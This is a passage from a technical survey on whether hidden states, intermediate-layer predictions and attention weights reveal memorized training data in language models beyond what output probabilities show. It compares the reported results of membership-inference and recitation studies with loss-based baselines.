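$$I_1 = \frac{1}{n}\left\|H^{-1}\nabla\text{loss}(x)\right\|^2, \qquad I_2 = 2\left(H^{-1}\nabla L_0\right)\cdot\left(H^{-1}\nabla\text{loss}(x)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $L_0$ is the loss from the other training records. $I_1$ measures how far the weights would move if $x$ had more influence on training, and $I_2$ measures whether that movement agrees with the pull of the other records. Nobody can compute either from the loss on $x$ alone.

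Suri and colleagues built an attack from this score and tried it on very small models. With a two-layer network trained on shopping records, it reached an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for an output-based attack that used 127 reference models and 0.531 for the loss alone. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new attack identified 13.7% of the members and the reference-model attack identified 4.7%. But the reference-model attack scored higher, 0.568 to 0.542, on a task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even.

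The new attack also requires the investigator to know every other record in the training set, and it became much weaker when the researchers relaxed this requirement. To check whether that knowledge explained the whole gain, they gave it to an output-based attack too. On a smaller version of the shopping dataset, the output-based attack reached an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the weight-based attack.

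These results refute the claim that the loss is always sufficient, but they provide little evidence about large language models. The derivation assumes that training has settled around a minimum of the loss, which may not be true of a model that sees most of its data only once or a few times. Scale is another obstacle, because the Hessian of a model with 8.19 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-8B, would have about $6.7 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Approximations avoid storing the full matrix, but Suri and colleagues found even these slow on their small networks.

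### Parameters are not activations

Both theoretical papers concern access to the model's parameters. A probe on hidden states gets much less information. It receives the activations that the parameters produce for one text, but not the gradients, which describe how training on that text would change the parameters.

In an older experiment on image classifiers, *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) found that an attack given the activations of every layer was no more accurate than one given only outputs. The paper attributed this to early layers computing simple features that aren't specific to the training data, and late layers leaking roughly the same information as the output. Gradients were more useful. Against a publicly available classifier, a gradient-based attack was right 74.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for an output-based attack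 and 50% for guessing. Language models may behave differently because they can store long passages word for word, and recent papers report large gains for probes on their hidden states.

Even if Sablayrolles and colleagues were right about the loss, hidden states could help the investigator estimate $\tau$. That estimate requires information about how difficult the text is, which hidden states may provide. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), linear probes on a small model's activations predicted whether a larger model would be confident about individual next tokens, with an AUC above 0.9. A probe on one model can therefore give a good indication of how another would do on the same text.

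That is close to estimating $\tau$, but $\tau$ requires models that never trained on the text. The tested model's own training may also distort the estimate. If a memorized text looks easy in the model's hidden states, correcting for difficulty removes some of the evidence of memorization, as subtracting entropy did in Ke and colleagues' experiments.

A small example shows how information about difficulty can help under a random split, where it has no relation to membership:

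| Text | In training data? | Loss | Typical loss without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, seen | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Easy, unseen | no | 2 | 2 |
| Hard, seen | yes | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, unseen | no | 4 | 4 |

Difficulty alone has an AUC of 0.5, because half of the easy texts and half of the hard texts are members. Loss alone has an AUC of 0.75, because it wrongly ranks the easy unseen text above the hard seen one. Subtracting the loss from the typical loss separates the groups perfectly. A probe could therefore improve on perplexity in a random split even if the hidden state supplied only the correction for difficulty and the only trace of training came from the loss.

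### Defining added information

Comparing a probe's score with a baseline's score would miss this kind of contribution. In the example, a hidden state that revealed only difficulty would score 0.25 below the loss and look useless. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a measure that avoids the problem. They train one probe on the baseline $B$ together with the representation $\phi(X)$, which here is the hidden state, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in performance on held-out data is the representation's contribution:

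$$\text{added information} = \text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

With AUC as the measure and the loss as the baseline, the example gives $1.0 - 0.75 = 0.25$. This is what the hidden state adds to the loss, with no penalty for lacking information the loss already provides. That matters for probes on the last position, because the losses on all the earlier tokens might be hard to reconstruct from there.

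Hewitt and colleagues tried both measures on parts of speech, which are often clear from the word alone. They used ELMo, an older language model, and took the word's own embedding as the baseline. The simple difference in scores fell from 0.20 bits at the first layer above the embedding to 0.16 at the second, which suggested that the model was losing grammatical information. The conditional measure fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline concerned information that the embedding already supplied.

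When performance is the negative of the average log loss, the formula estimates a quantity called conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

Here $Y$ is the label, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average log loss that any probe in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, can achieve. $\mathcal{V}$-information is useful because it counts only the information that probes in this family can use. Ordinary mutual information places no limit on computation, so by that measure an encrypted document is as informative about its topic as the original, and hidden states can never be more informative than the text they are computed from.

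Some evidence suggests that this difference matters in practice. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from a single next-token distribution. They supplied the distribution either in full or converted into the equivalent of the hidden state, two forms that contain essentially the same information. The converted form raised exact recoveries from 17.0% to 24.3% for the chat version of Llama 2, but results for the base version were nearly equal, at 26.6% and 27.0%.

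How much information hidden states add therefore depends on both the probe family and the baseline. If the baseline already includes the log-ratios of enough token probabilities, a linear probe gains nothing in principle from the normalized last hidden state. It could still gain from an intermediate layer, and a more flexible probe might gain where a linear one does not. In the four-text example, adding the hidden state to the loss raises the AUC by 0.25, but the hidden state adds nothing if the baseline also includes the loss under a good reference model.

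## Does a memorized token reach the top rank earlier, and does that beat its final probability?

The simplest way to use an intermediate layer is to turn its hidden state into a prediction of the next token. A memorized token might become the leading prediction in an earlier layer than one the model infers from context, and a detector could use that difference. A 2022 experiment on English idioms found that memorized words follow a recognizable path through the layers. But a word's final probability was nearly as useful as the whole path for telling memorized idioms from others.

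### The logit lens and the promotion layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's own output step to the hidden state after any layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

At the last layer, this is the model's actual output. At an earlier layer, it is the output the model would give if all the remaining layers added nothing. The result is often meaningful because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave what looked like nonsense, later layers gave the right kind of word, and the last layers converged on the final output.

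Sorting the probabilities in $p_\ell$ gives every token a rank in every layer, with rank 1 for the most probable. The promotion layer is the first layer from which the token that the model finally predicts stays at rank 1. This invented example follows three tokens through a model with six layers:

| Layer | "ear" after "play it by": rank | "ear": probability | "the" after "she sat down on": rank | "red" after "the car was painted": rank |
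|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | 0.00 | 30 | 900 |
| 2 | 340 | 0.00 | 1 | 150 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

"Ear" reaches rank 1 in layer 3 but loses it in layer 4, so its promotion layer is 5. The promotion layer is 6 for "red" and 2 for "the." The token from the idiom is promoted earlier than the color of the car, but later than one of the most common words in English. Rank also doesn't measure the model's confidence. "Ear" ends with a probability of 0.85, while "red" could be at rank 1 with a probability of 0.15.

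The definition requires the token to stay at the top rank because a token that reaches it early can lose it in later layers. *PatchLens* (2026) warns about this with the example of a token that ranks first at layer 10 and then drops.

The promotion layer also depends on more than the predicted word. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) calls it the saturation layer and gives an example from the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The model predicted "artist" at two positions in the same text, but one prediction settled at layer 25 and the other at layer 40. The paper also reports predictions that settled well before the last layer in a copy of the model with random weights, which cannot have memorized anything.

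### How memorized idioms move through the layers

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, looked for phrases that a model could complete only from memory. The last word had to be the only correct ending in any ordinary context, and predicting it had to require the entire prompt. "Crying over spilt" meets both conditions. Going by meaning alone, the next word could be "wine" or "juice", but the idiom requires "milk", and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" is enough to predict it. "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition because a model might predict "dogs" from "cats" alone.

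They gathered idioms from three existing datasets and a website, and removed those with fewer than four words. They also removed an idiom if at least three of four language models could predict its ending from part of the prompt, or if a word in the prompt was too close in meaning to the ending. These filters removed more than half of the idioms, leaving 814.

An idiom counted as memorized by a model if that model correctly predicted its last word (or the first token of that word), so the label comes from the model's output. GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of the 814 idioms, and GPT-2 Large completed 392. The researchers also tested two versions of BERT, which fills in a hidden word instead of continuing a text. BERT-base completed 230 idioms, and BERT-large completed 305. They compared these idioms with short Wikipedia passages and with the idioms each model failed to complete. In every group,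 they tracked the token that the model finally predicted, whether or not it was correct.

In memorized idioms, the token rose in rank before it rose in probability. In the first phase, which the paper calls candidate promotion, the token climbed from a rank in the thousands to near the top while its probability stayed close to zero. This is possible because the early distributions are spread over tens of thousands of tokens, so even the top-ranked token can have a tiny probability. In GPT-2 Large, this phase lasted until about layer 20 of 36, when the token's probability was still below 0.1. In the second phase, confidence boosting, the probability rose steeply to an average above 0.6. For failed idioms and Wikipedia text, the two phases were less distinct and the final probability averaged only about 0.2.

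In both GPT-2 models, memorized tokens started further from the top rank than other tokens did. Their average starting rank was about 6,000 in GPT-2 Medium, compared with 3,000 for the others, and about 3,000 in GPT-2 Large, compared with 1,500. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to local patterns such as common word pairs. Those patterns help with ordinary predictions, but the ending of an idiom depends on the whole prompt.

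Another possible explanation is that idioms tend to end in rarer words. The researchers found only a weak correlation between a token's rank in the first layer and its frequency in Wikipedia, −0.22 in GPT-2 Medium and −0.18 in GPT-2 Large. But their correlation measures straight-line relationships, so it could understate the connection, because ranks and word frequencies are both very unevenly distributed.

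Individual idioms also vary widely around these averages. The researchers sorted GPT-2 Medium's memorized idioms into seven groups by the similarity of their paths, and the largest group, 55% of the idioms, started near the top. A minority with very poor starting ranks must therefore account for much of the average starting rank of 6,000. All seven groups showed the steep rise in probability, which makes it a more consistent sign of a memorized idiom than the starting rank.

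### Switching off feed-forward layers

Haviv and colleagues tested what different layers contribute by switching off parts of GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward blocks. Each block outputs a weighted sum of 4,096 vectors, with weights that depend on the input. For 100 memorized idioms, they zeroed either the ten largest terms in this sum or all the others, in up to three consecutive layers at a time, and counted how often the predicted token changed.

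Keeping only the ten largest contributions from the first layer changed every prediction. The effect shrank quickly over the first 10 of the 24 layers and more slowly after that. In the upper layers, the intervention rarely changed the predicted token but lowered its probability by up to 33%. This matches the two phases, in which early layers select the token and later layers raise its probability.

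But the experiment does not show that early layers store the idioms. The researchers ran it only on memorized idioms, so ordinary predictions might depend on the early layers just as much. Damage to an early layer also affects the input of every later layer, so it should be more disruptive than damage to a later layer for any kind of text.

Haviv and colleagues also repeated the rank and probability measurements with 17,855 factual statements, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". GPT-2 Medium completed 786 of them correctly. Its predictions for these went through the same two phases, but in the last two layers the average probability of the predicted token fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The researchers examined 100 of these statements and found that 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five, so the last layers may be spreading probability over valid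 alternatives.

For facts, an intermediate layer might be more useful to a detector than the output. The final probability of 0.21 is close to the average for ordinary Wikipedia text, but the probability two layers earlier is about three times as high. The paper did not train a classifier on the facts, so it did not test this.

### Do all the layers beat the last one?

For the idioms, the researchers did run that comparison. They trained logistic regression classifiers to distinguish memorized idioms from failed ones, using ten splits into training and test data. Each test set had equal numbers of both kinds, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table shows accuracy in percent:

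| Input to the classifier | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer probability | 79.5 ± 3.5 | 83.3 ± 2.3 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 74.2 ± 4.8 |
| Probabilities from all layers | 84.6 ± 2.8 | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 84.2 ± 1.8 | 77.6 ± 3.3 |
| Ranks from all layers | 63.2 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 2.7 | 73.3 ± 3.3 | 64.5 ± 3.6 |
| Probabilities and ranks | 83.6 ± 2.7 | 82.9 ± 2.9 | 82.7 ± 2.2 | 76.9 ± 2.9 |
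| Final hidden state | 72.0 ± 2.1 | 72.5 ± 3.7 | 72.7 ± 2.9 | 66.0 ± 3.0 |
| Token ids | 58.0 ± 0.2 | 59.4 ± 0.2 | 58.8 ± 0.2 | 71.6 ± 0.2 |

Using the probabilities from all layers improved accuracy in every model, by 3.9 percentage points on average. The paper does not define its ± values, but they are probably standard deviations across the splits. If so, and if the two accuracies vary independently, the standard deviation of their difference for GPT-2 Medium is $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 4.5$ points. The last column of the next table converts each gain into a number of test idioms, assuming each test set contained a fifth of the memorized idioms and an equal number of failed ones.

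| Model | Gain from using all layers | Spread of the difference | Extra idioms classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.1 points | 4.5 points | about 7 of 146 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.7 points | 3.3 points | about 1 of 157 |
| BERT-base | 6.5 points | 2.9 points | about 6 of 92 |
| BERT-large | 3.4 points | 5.8 points | about 4 of 122 |

Only the gain for BERT-base is clearly larger than the spread. This comparison may be too strict. If both classifiers used the same splits, the difference between them would probably vary less than their individual accuracies. Since all four gains are positive, intermediate probabilities probably help a little. The benefit was close to zero for GPT-2 Large, the larger of the two models that generate text the way current models do.

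Ranks were much less useful. On their own, they scored 4.4 to 23.8 points below the last-layer probability across the four models. Adding them to the probabilities lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. If that drop is real, the likely cause is overfitting, because extra inputs cannot remove information and each classifier had only about 650 training idioms. A classifier that used only token ids, which only identify tokens in the vocabulary, did as well as the ranks for GPT-2 Large and better for BERT-large.

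None of these classifiers used the promotion layer as an input. A linear classifier treats a move from rank 6,000 to rank 5,999 the same as a move from rank 2 to rank 1, although only the second changes the top prediction. The promotion layer or the logarithm of the rank might therefore work better than raw ranks.

A linear classifier trained on the final hidden state also did worse than the last-layer probability, even though the model computes that probability from the hidden state. The classifier could not learn to use this information from so few examples, because GPT-2 Medium's hidden state has 1,024 numbers, more than the number of training idioms, and the probability of the top token is not a linear function of them.

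The labels record only whether the model completed the idiom, which limits what any of these results can show. Haviv and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have memorized some of the idioms it failed to complete.

### When the logit lens gives the wrong reading

The logit lens assumes that hidden states represent information in the same way at every layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the representation drifts from layer to layer. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the current input token instead of a plausible next one in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favored certain tokens. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs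 of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates each hidden state into the form that the output layer expects:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. The researchers trained them on ordinary text to match the model's final distribution as closely as possible, while keeping the model fixed. This training needs no memorization labels.

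The choice of lens can reverse a finding about early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues attribute this result to the logit lens failing to decode those layers.

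They also checked whether the tuned lens itself creates a bias toward common words. They trained a new version in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers, so the bias probably comes from the hidden states.

This makes the starting ranks in the idiom experiment hard to interpret. Haviv and colleagues decoded every layer with the model's own output matrix, a method that is least reliable in the early layers. The gap between 6,000 and 3,000 may reflect the method as well as the model. Their measurements from later layers are more reliable because both lenses converge on the same output.

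The tuned lens may make a different mistake. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may produce an answer before the model's later layers have computed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the criticism that when a prompt requires unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip them and show the final answer. Promotion layers measured with the tuned lens could therefore be too early.

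A newer method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies a layer's hidden state by a matrix before applying the output layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) computed this matrix by averaging, over 1,000 prompts, how small changes in the layer's hidden state alter the final hidden states. It found readable concepts in the middle layers, but roughly the first third of the model was mostly unreadable. In one example with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predicted next token dominated the lens's output only in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens is therefore useful for studying intermediate reasoning, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring whether a token reaches the top rank early.

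### Common and predictable words settle early

Even with an accurate lens, a token can reach the top rank early without being memorized. Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. The pattern was the same when they measured the layer from which a token stayed at the top. A passage with many function words will therefore tend to have a low average promotion layer, whether or not the model trained on it.

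Later tokens in a phrase also tend to reach the top rank at earlier layers. When Pythia-6.9B recalled facts with three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. A recited passage should also contain many tokens that reach the top rank early because the preceding words make them obvious, but so should any stock phrase.

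*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the correct next token first ranked highest in GPT-2 Small, across 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The correct token ranked highest after the first of 12 layers in 9.7% of cases, and after at least one layer in 47%. "Lincoln" following "Abraham" ranked highest after the first layer. The model must have learned this pair in training, but many texts contain it, so its early rise is not evidence that the model saw any particular one.

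Other familiar completions settled much later. "Moon" overtook "planet" only in the eleventh layer, and "second", in a prompt about the speed of light, reached the top only in the twelfth. In Balogh's figures, the correct token reached the top at some layer for 47% of the text but was the final prediction for only 39%, so about one in six of the correct tokens that reached the top lost their place before the end.

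Belrose and colleagues tested whether an answer that settles in an early layer is a sign of an easy example. Using 143 checkpoints saved during Pythia-12B's training, they recorded when in training the model's answer to each multiple-choice question stopped changing, and compared this with the layer at which the answer settled in the fully trained model. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative on two tasks and as low as −0.34.

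Questions that the model learned early in training therefore also tend to settle in early layers. This is a problem for a detector that treats early promotion as evidence of memorization. An unusual passage that a model can reproduce only by memorizing it is likely to be hard to learn, so its tokens might settle late.

A random split like that of Banaei and colleagues could separate memorized text from text that is merely easy to predict. Researchers could then test whether adding the promotion layer improves a classifier that already has the token's final probability. Neither the idiom experiment nor these studies of depth included such a test.

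### The same late rise in twenty models

The steep rise in probability that Haviv and colleagues observed also occurs in unmemorized text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) studied 20 models from six families, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. It counted a sequence as memorized if the model correctly continued a 32-token prompt for another 32 tokens, and as unmemorized if none of the 32 generated tokens matched.

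Using the logit lens, Chen and colleagues found that token probabilities rose gradually in the early layers and then sharply in the later ones, for both memorized and unmemorized text. They conclude that the late rise is mainly a general part of producing output. But memorized tokens often had probabilities above 0.5 in the later layers, well above those of unmemorized tokens. Since this gap is still present in the last layer, a detector can measure much of it from the final probability alone.

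Some of the gap also comes from how the sequences were labeled. To recite a whole sequence under greedy decoding, the model must rank every correct token first, and the comparison leaves out all the sequences that the model got partly right. The gap may also partly reflect how common and predictable the tokens are. In Pythia-12B, 74% of the memorized sequences were highly structured text such as code, and across the models, unmemorized sequences tended to contain rarer tokens.

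Another of their experiments suggests a signal that the final probability might not capture. They added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer and compared the attention heads of the disturbed and undisturbed models. Similarity fell in the early layers and then recovered, but recovered less for memorized sequences. They take this to mean that exact recall depends on more fragile computations. They did not test the effect as a detector, and the differences in text type could also contribute to it.

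Some evidence suggests that leaked answers can become probable in earlier layers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced answer tokens through the layers of Qwen2.5-Math, a model it links to leaked test answers. The answer's probability rose around layers 18 to 20, dropped, and rose again at layer 23. In two control models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, it stayed negligible until the last few layers. This is consistent with early promotion, but the comparison is between different models rather than between seen and unseen questions in the same model. The logit lens also works differently across models, so the leak may not be the only reason for the difference.

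If the answer loses the top rank during the drop between the two rises, its promotion layer comes after the drop, so the first rise does not affect the score. A detector that uses predictions from all layers, such as *LogitTrace* (2025), could still detect the first rise.

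## Can hidden states help when the model recites text word for word?

An investigator who has the whole passage gains almost nothing from hidden states, because the output probabilities already show whether the model recites it. Hidden states could still help predict recitation or distinguish memorized text from text that any good model could complete. Several studies report that attention weights or activations identify recited text well, but most didn't test an output-based score on the same examples, so their results can't show that internal states work better.

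### With the full passage, the output settles the question

Suppose the real continuation of a prompt is "shall not be liable", and the model gives its tokens these probabilities:

| Real token | Its probability | Probability of its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| shall | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| not | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| be | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| liable | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Every real token ranks first, so greedy decoding reproduces the phrase. If the most likely alternative to "be" had a probability of 0.50 instead, greedy decoding would pick it and the recitation would fail, but the perplexity of the real phrase would still be 1.34. The real tokens' probabilities nearly determine whether greedy decoding reproduces the text, and comparing each one with the probability of its most likely alternative fully determines it. This comparison takes a single pass over the text, because greedy decoding matches the real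 text until its first error. It has an AUC of 1.0 on greedy labels, so no internal-state detector can score higher on them.

The output is just as informative when the model samples its tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* gives the example of a 50-token continuation whose first token has a probability of 1% and whose other tokens have 99% each. Greedy decoding misses it at the first token, but sampling would produce it about 0.6% of the time, which is the product of the token probabilities.

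Internal states could help more in two other tasks, prediction and explanation. In prediction, the detector has only the prompt, the first few generated tokens or a partly trained model. In explanation, the investigator knows that the model completes a text and wants to know whether it stored the text or inferred it from the context.

### Predicting a recitation from the prompt

At the end of a prompt, an output-based detector can use the prompt's perplexity and the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. Hidden states might contain more information about later tokens. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) describes earlier research in which certain prompt tokens acted as triggers, and the lower-layer hidden states at those tokens encoded influential tokens of the memorized continuation.

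Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether hidden states can predict a memorized answer before the model produces any output, though not for long passages. In one task, they trained models to add four numbers, but to answer with a fixed code whenever the last two numbers were one of ten special pairs. When a special pair appeared with new numbers in front of it, the model sometimes gave the code and sometimes the correct sum. The researchers collected pairs of nearly identical prompts that led to different behavior, such as the same sum with the first two numbers swapped. Classifiers trained on the hidden states at the end of the prompt could tell the two behaviors apart, and did so much better in deeper layers.

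The pairing removes most differences between the texts. But the researchers did not test an output-based score, so the study cannot show that hidden states predict better than outputs. Such a score would probably have done very well, because the answer starts immediately after the prompt and the most probable next token already shows whether the model will give a code or a number. A classifier on an intermediate layer could reveal this only a fraction of a forward pass earlier.

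A long passage would be a more useful test because its first token may fit many continuations. Researchers could give one classifier the prompt's perplexity and the first token's entropy, give a second classifier the same inputs plus the hidden states, and see which better predicts an exact match over the next 50 tokens. No 2026 study appears to have made this comparison.

### Predicting memorization during training

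Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, directly compared hidden states with output probabilities, but for models choosing answers instead of reciting text. They fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each on question-answering datasets. They paused training when the median loss had fallen by 95% and tried to predict which examples the finished model would memorize. To label the examples, they trained 100 more models on random subsets of the data. An example counted as memorized if an attack based on these models rated it at least 55 times as likely to be in the training data as not.

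Two of their predictors came from the output. One was the loss, and the other was the logit gap, which is the raw score of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong answer. The other two came from the hidden state at the last position. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the state is among the training examples. Pointwise sliced mutual information (PSMI) measures how well it fits the correct answer:

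$$\text{PSMI}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta^{\top}x,\,y)}{p(\theta^{\top}x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $y$ is the correct answer, and the average is over random directions $\theta$. A low value means that examples with similar hidden states usually have a different answer. The model can't learn such an example from general patterns, so it is likely to memorize it later. For the same reason, a high loss at this stage predicts memorization, although in a finished model it is a low loss that suggests memorization.

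With the model Gemma on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, PSMI had an AUC of 0.776, the loss 0.772 and the logit gap 0.768. Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. Across five combinations of model and dataset, PSMI, the loss and the logit gap had very similar averages. The labels may favor the output-based predictors, since the attack used to create the labels also uses the logit gap.

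A practical advantage of PSMI is that a threshold of zero works reasonably well without tuning. On average, it caught 65.8% of the examples that the model later memorized, while wrongly flagging 23.3% of the others. Llama 2 memorized only 2.8% of the MMLU examples. At that frequency, these average rates would make about 7.5% of the flags correct. The paper recommends the loss for researchers who can tune the threshold, because it can then do better than PSMI.

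A simpler, output-based way to predict recitation is to check whether a partly trained model already recites the sequence. Dentan and colleagues cite results from Biderman and colleagues, who tried this about 16% of the way through training Pythia-6.9B. The check found 51.3% of the sequences that the finished model would recite, and 91.9% of its flags were correct. A hidden-state predictor would be most useful for the other half, which the partly trained model had not yet memorized.

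### Separating stored text from predictable text with outputs

A model can complete some strings perfectly without having stored them. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of "lorem ipsum" repeated many times and a list that runs "int t30, int t31, int t32".

Outputs can still separate stored text from predictable text if the investigator has something to compare them with. In Cooper and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, 10-token continuations produced many false alarms, but 50-token continuations produced almost none. OLMo 2 32B recited the next 50 tokens of 0.74% of 5,000 passages from its training data, but of only one of 5,000 newer passages, and its text turned out to be in the training data too.

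They then looked for a probability that unseen passages rarely exceed. This threshold was 0.95 for 10-token continuations and about 9 in a million for 50-token continuations, because a model almost never gives a long unseen text even that much probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the longer continuations also showed evidence of memorization in more passages (2.64% against 1.06%, after subtracting the false-positive rate). The newer passages may differ in topic, which could account for part of the gap.

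The same method can find memorized text that the model would almost never recite. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author to set a probability threshold of $10^{-21}$ for Llama 3.1 70B. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had probabilities above this threshold, but only 12.3% of the novel was in passages that the model would be likely to produce word for word within 100,000 attempts. A single comparison book cannot guarantee a particular false-positive rate, but output probabilities contain far more information than a yes-or-no test of recitation.

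Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, make a similar comparison for individual tokens, using a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{tested}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models easily predict "is", so its score is near zero. The digits score high if only the tested model has learned them. In one test, the researchers used scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models to identify the tokens that Pythia-6.9B predicted better because the sequence was in its training data. The scores had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the tested model's confidence alone. Like the scores, the labels appear to be differences in output probability, which would favor this kind of score.

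They also use hidden states, but as a substitute for the reference model. They derive probe directions from the hidden states and loss gradients at high-scoring tokens. During generation, the probe determines where to intervene to prevent recitation. Avoiding a second model is a practical reason to use hidden states, even if they contain no better signal than the output probabilities used to build the probe.

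### Attention weights and the categories of recited text

*Guess or Recall?* is the most detailed attempt to use attention weights to separate stored text from predictable text. It started from the work of Prashanth and colleagues, who divided recited sequences into three categories. "Recite" is text with more than five copies in the training data, "reconstruct" is text that follows a repeating or counting pattern, and "recollect" is the rest of the recited text. Non-memorized text is a fourth class.

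Dentan and colleagues took passages of 64 tokens and recorded how strongly each token attended to the ones before it in every layer of three Pythia models. This gives a grid of numbers for each layer, so they used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They trained each network on 4,000 passages per category. They scored each set of categories by the lowest F1 score among its categories. The F1 score penalizes both missed examples and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100.

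The original four classes had a minimum F1 of 64.7. The researchers tried 54 sets of categories, and the best had three classes and a minimum F1 of 89.0. Its classes were non-memorized text, "guess" (recited text whose second half is largely predictable from the first) and "recall" (all other recited text). Three classes are easier to separate than four, but this set still scored higher after a correction for chance, with 83.6 against 63.7 for the best set of four.

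The networks relied on different layers for the two kinds of recited text. For "guess", the lower layers mattered most, especially where attention linked repeated phrases. For "recall", the most important signals were short-range links in the last layers. The researchers concluded that text memorized from only a few copies has no distinct mechanism, because the networks often misclassified "recollect". This conclusion is less secure because the networks had limited training data and did not use the feed-forward blocks.

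The study did not test any output-based score on these passages, so it cannot show that attention weights work better. The networks also analyzed the complete passage, including the part that the model had to recite. With that access, two simple checks would reproduce all three labels. The first identifies recited passages by checking whether every token in the second half is the model's top prediction, and the second applies the rules that define "guess", which use only the text. The high accuracy shows that attention patterns reflect these categories, but a detector could assign the same labels without using attention.

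Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, measured outputs and attention on the same passages. In Pythia-2.8B, the average gap between the two highest raw token scores was 8.79 for memorized passages and 2.01 for others. Attention was almost entirely on one position 1.4 times as often in memorized passages as in others. These group averages don't show how well either measure would classify individual passages. The researchers left a comparison with equally predictable unmemorized text to future work.

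### Activations of recited text

*ROME* (Li, Zhao and Wen, 2024) compared text features, output probabilities and hidden states in Llama 2 7B. The study used idioms from Haviv and colleagues and counted an idiom as memorized if the model produced its last word. The average probability of the predicted word was 0.397 for memorized idioms and 0.270 for the rest. If both groups followed normal curves with the variances the paper reports, this difference would give an AUC of about 0.74. The values in the hidden states varied slightly less for memorized idioms, with a variance of 1.60 against 1.75. The paper doesn't report how much this variance differs from one idiom to the next, so we can't make a similar estimate for hidden states. The researchers measured both kinds of feature on the same examples but didn't build a detector from either, so the study doesn't show which would detect memorized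 text better.

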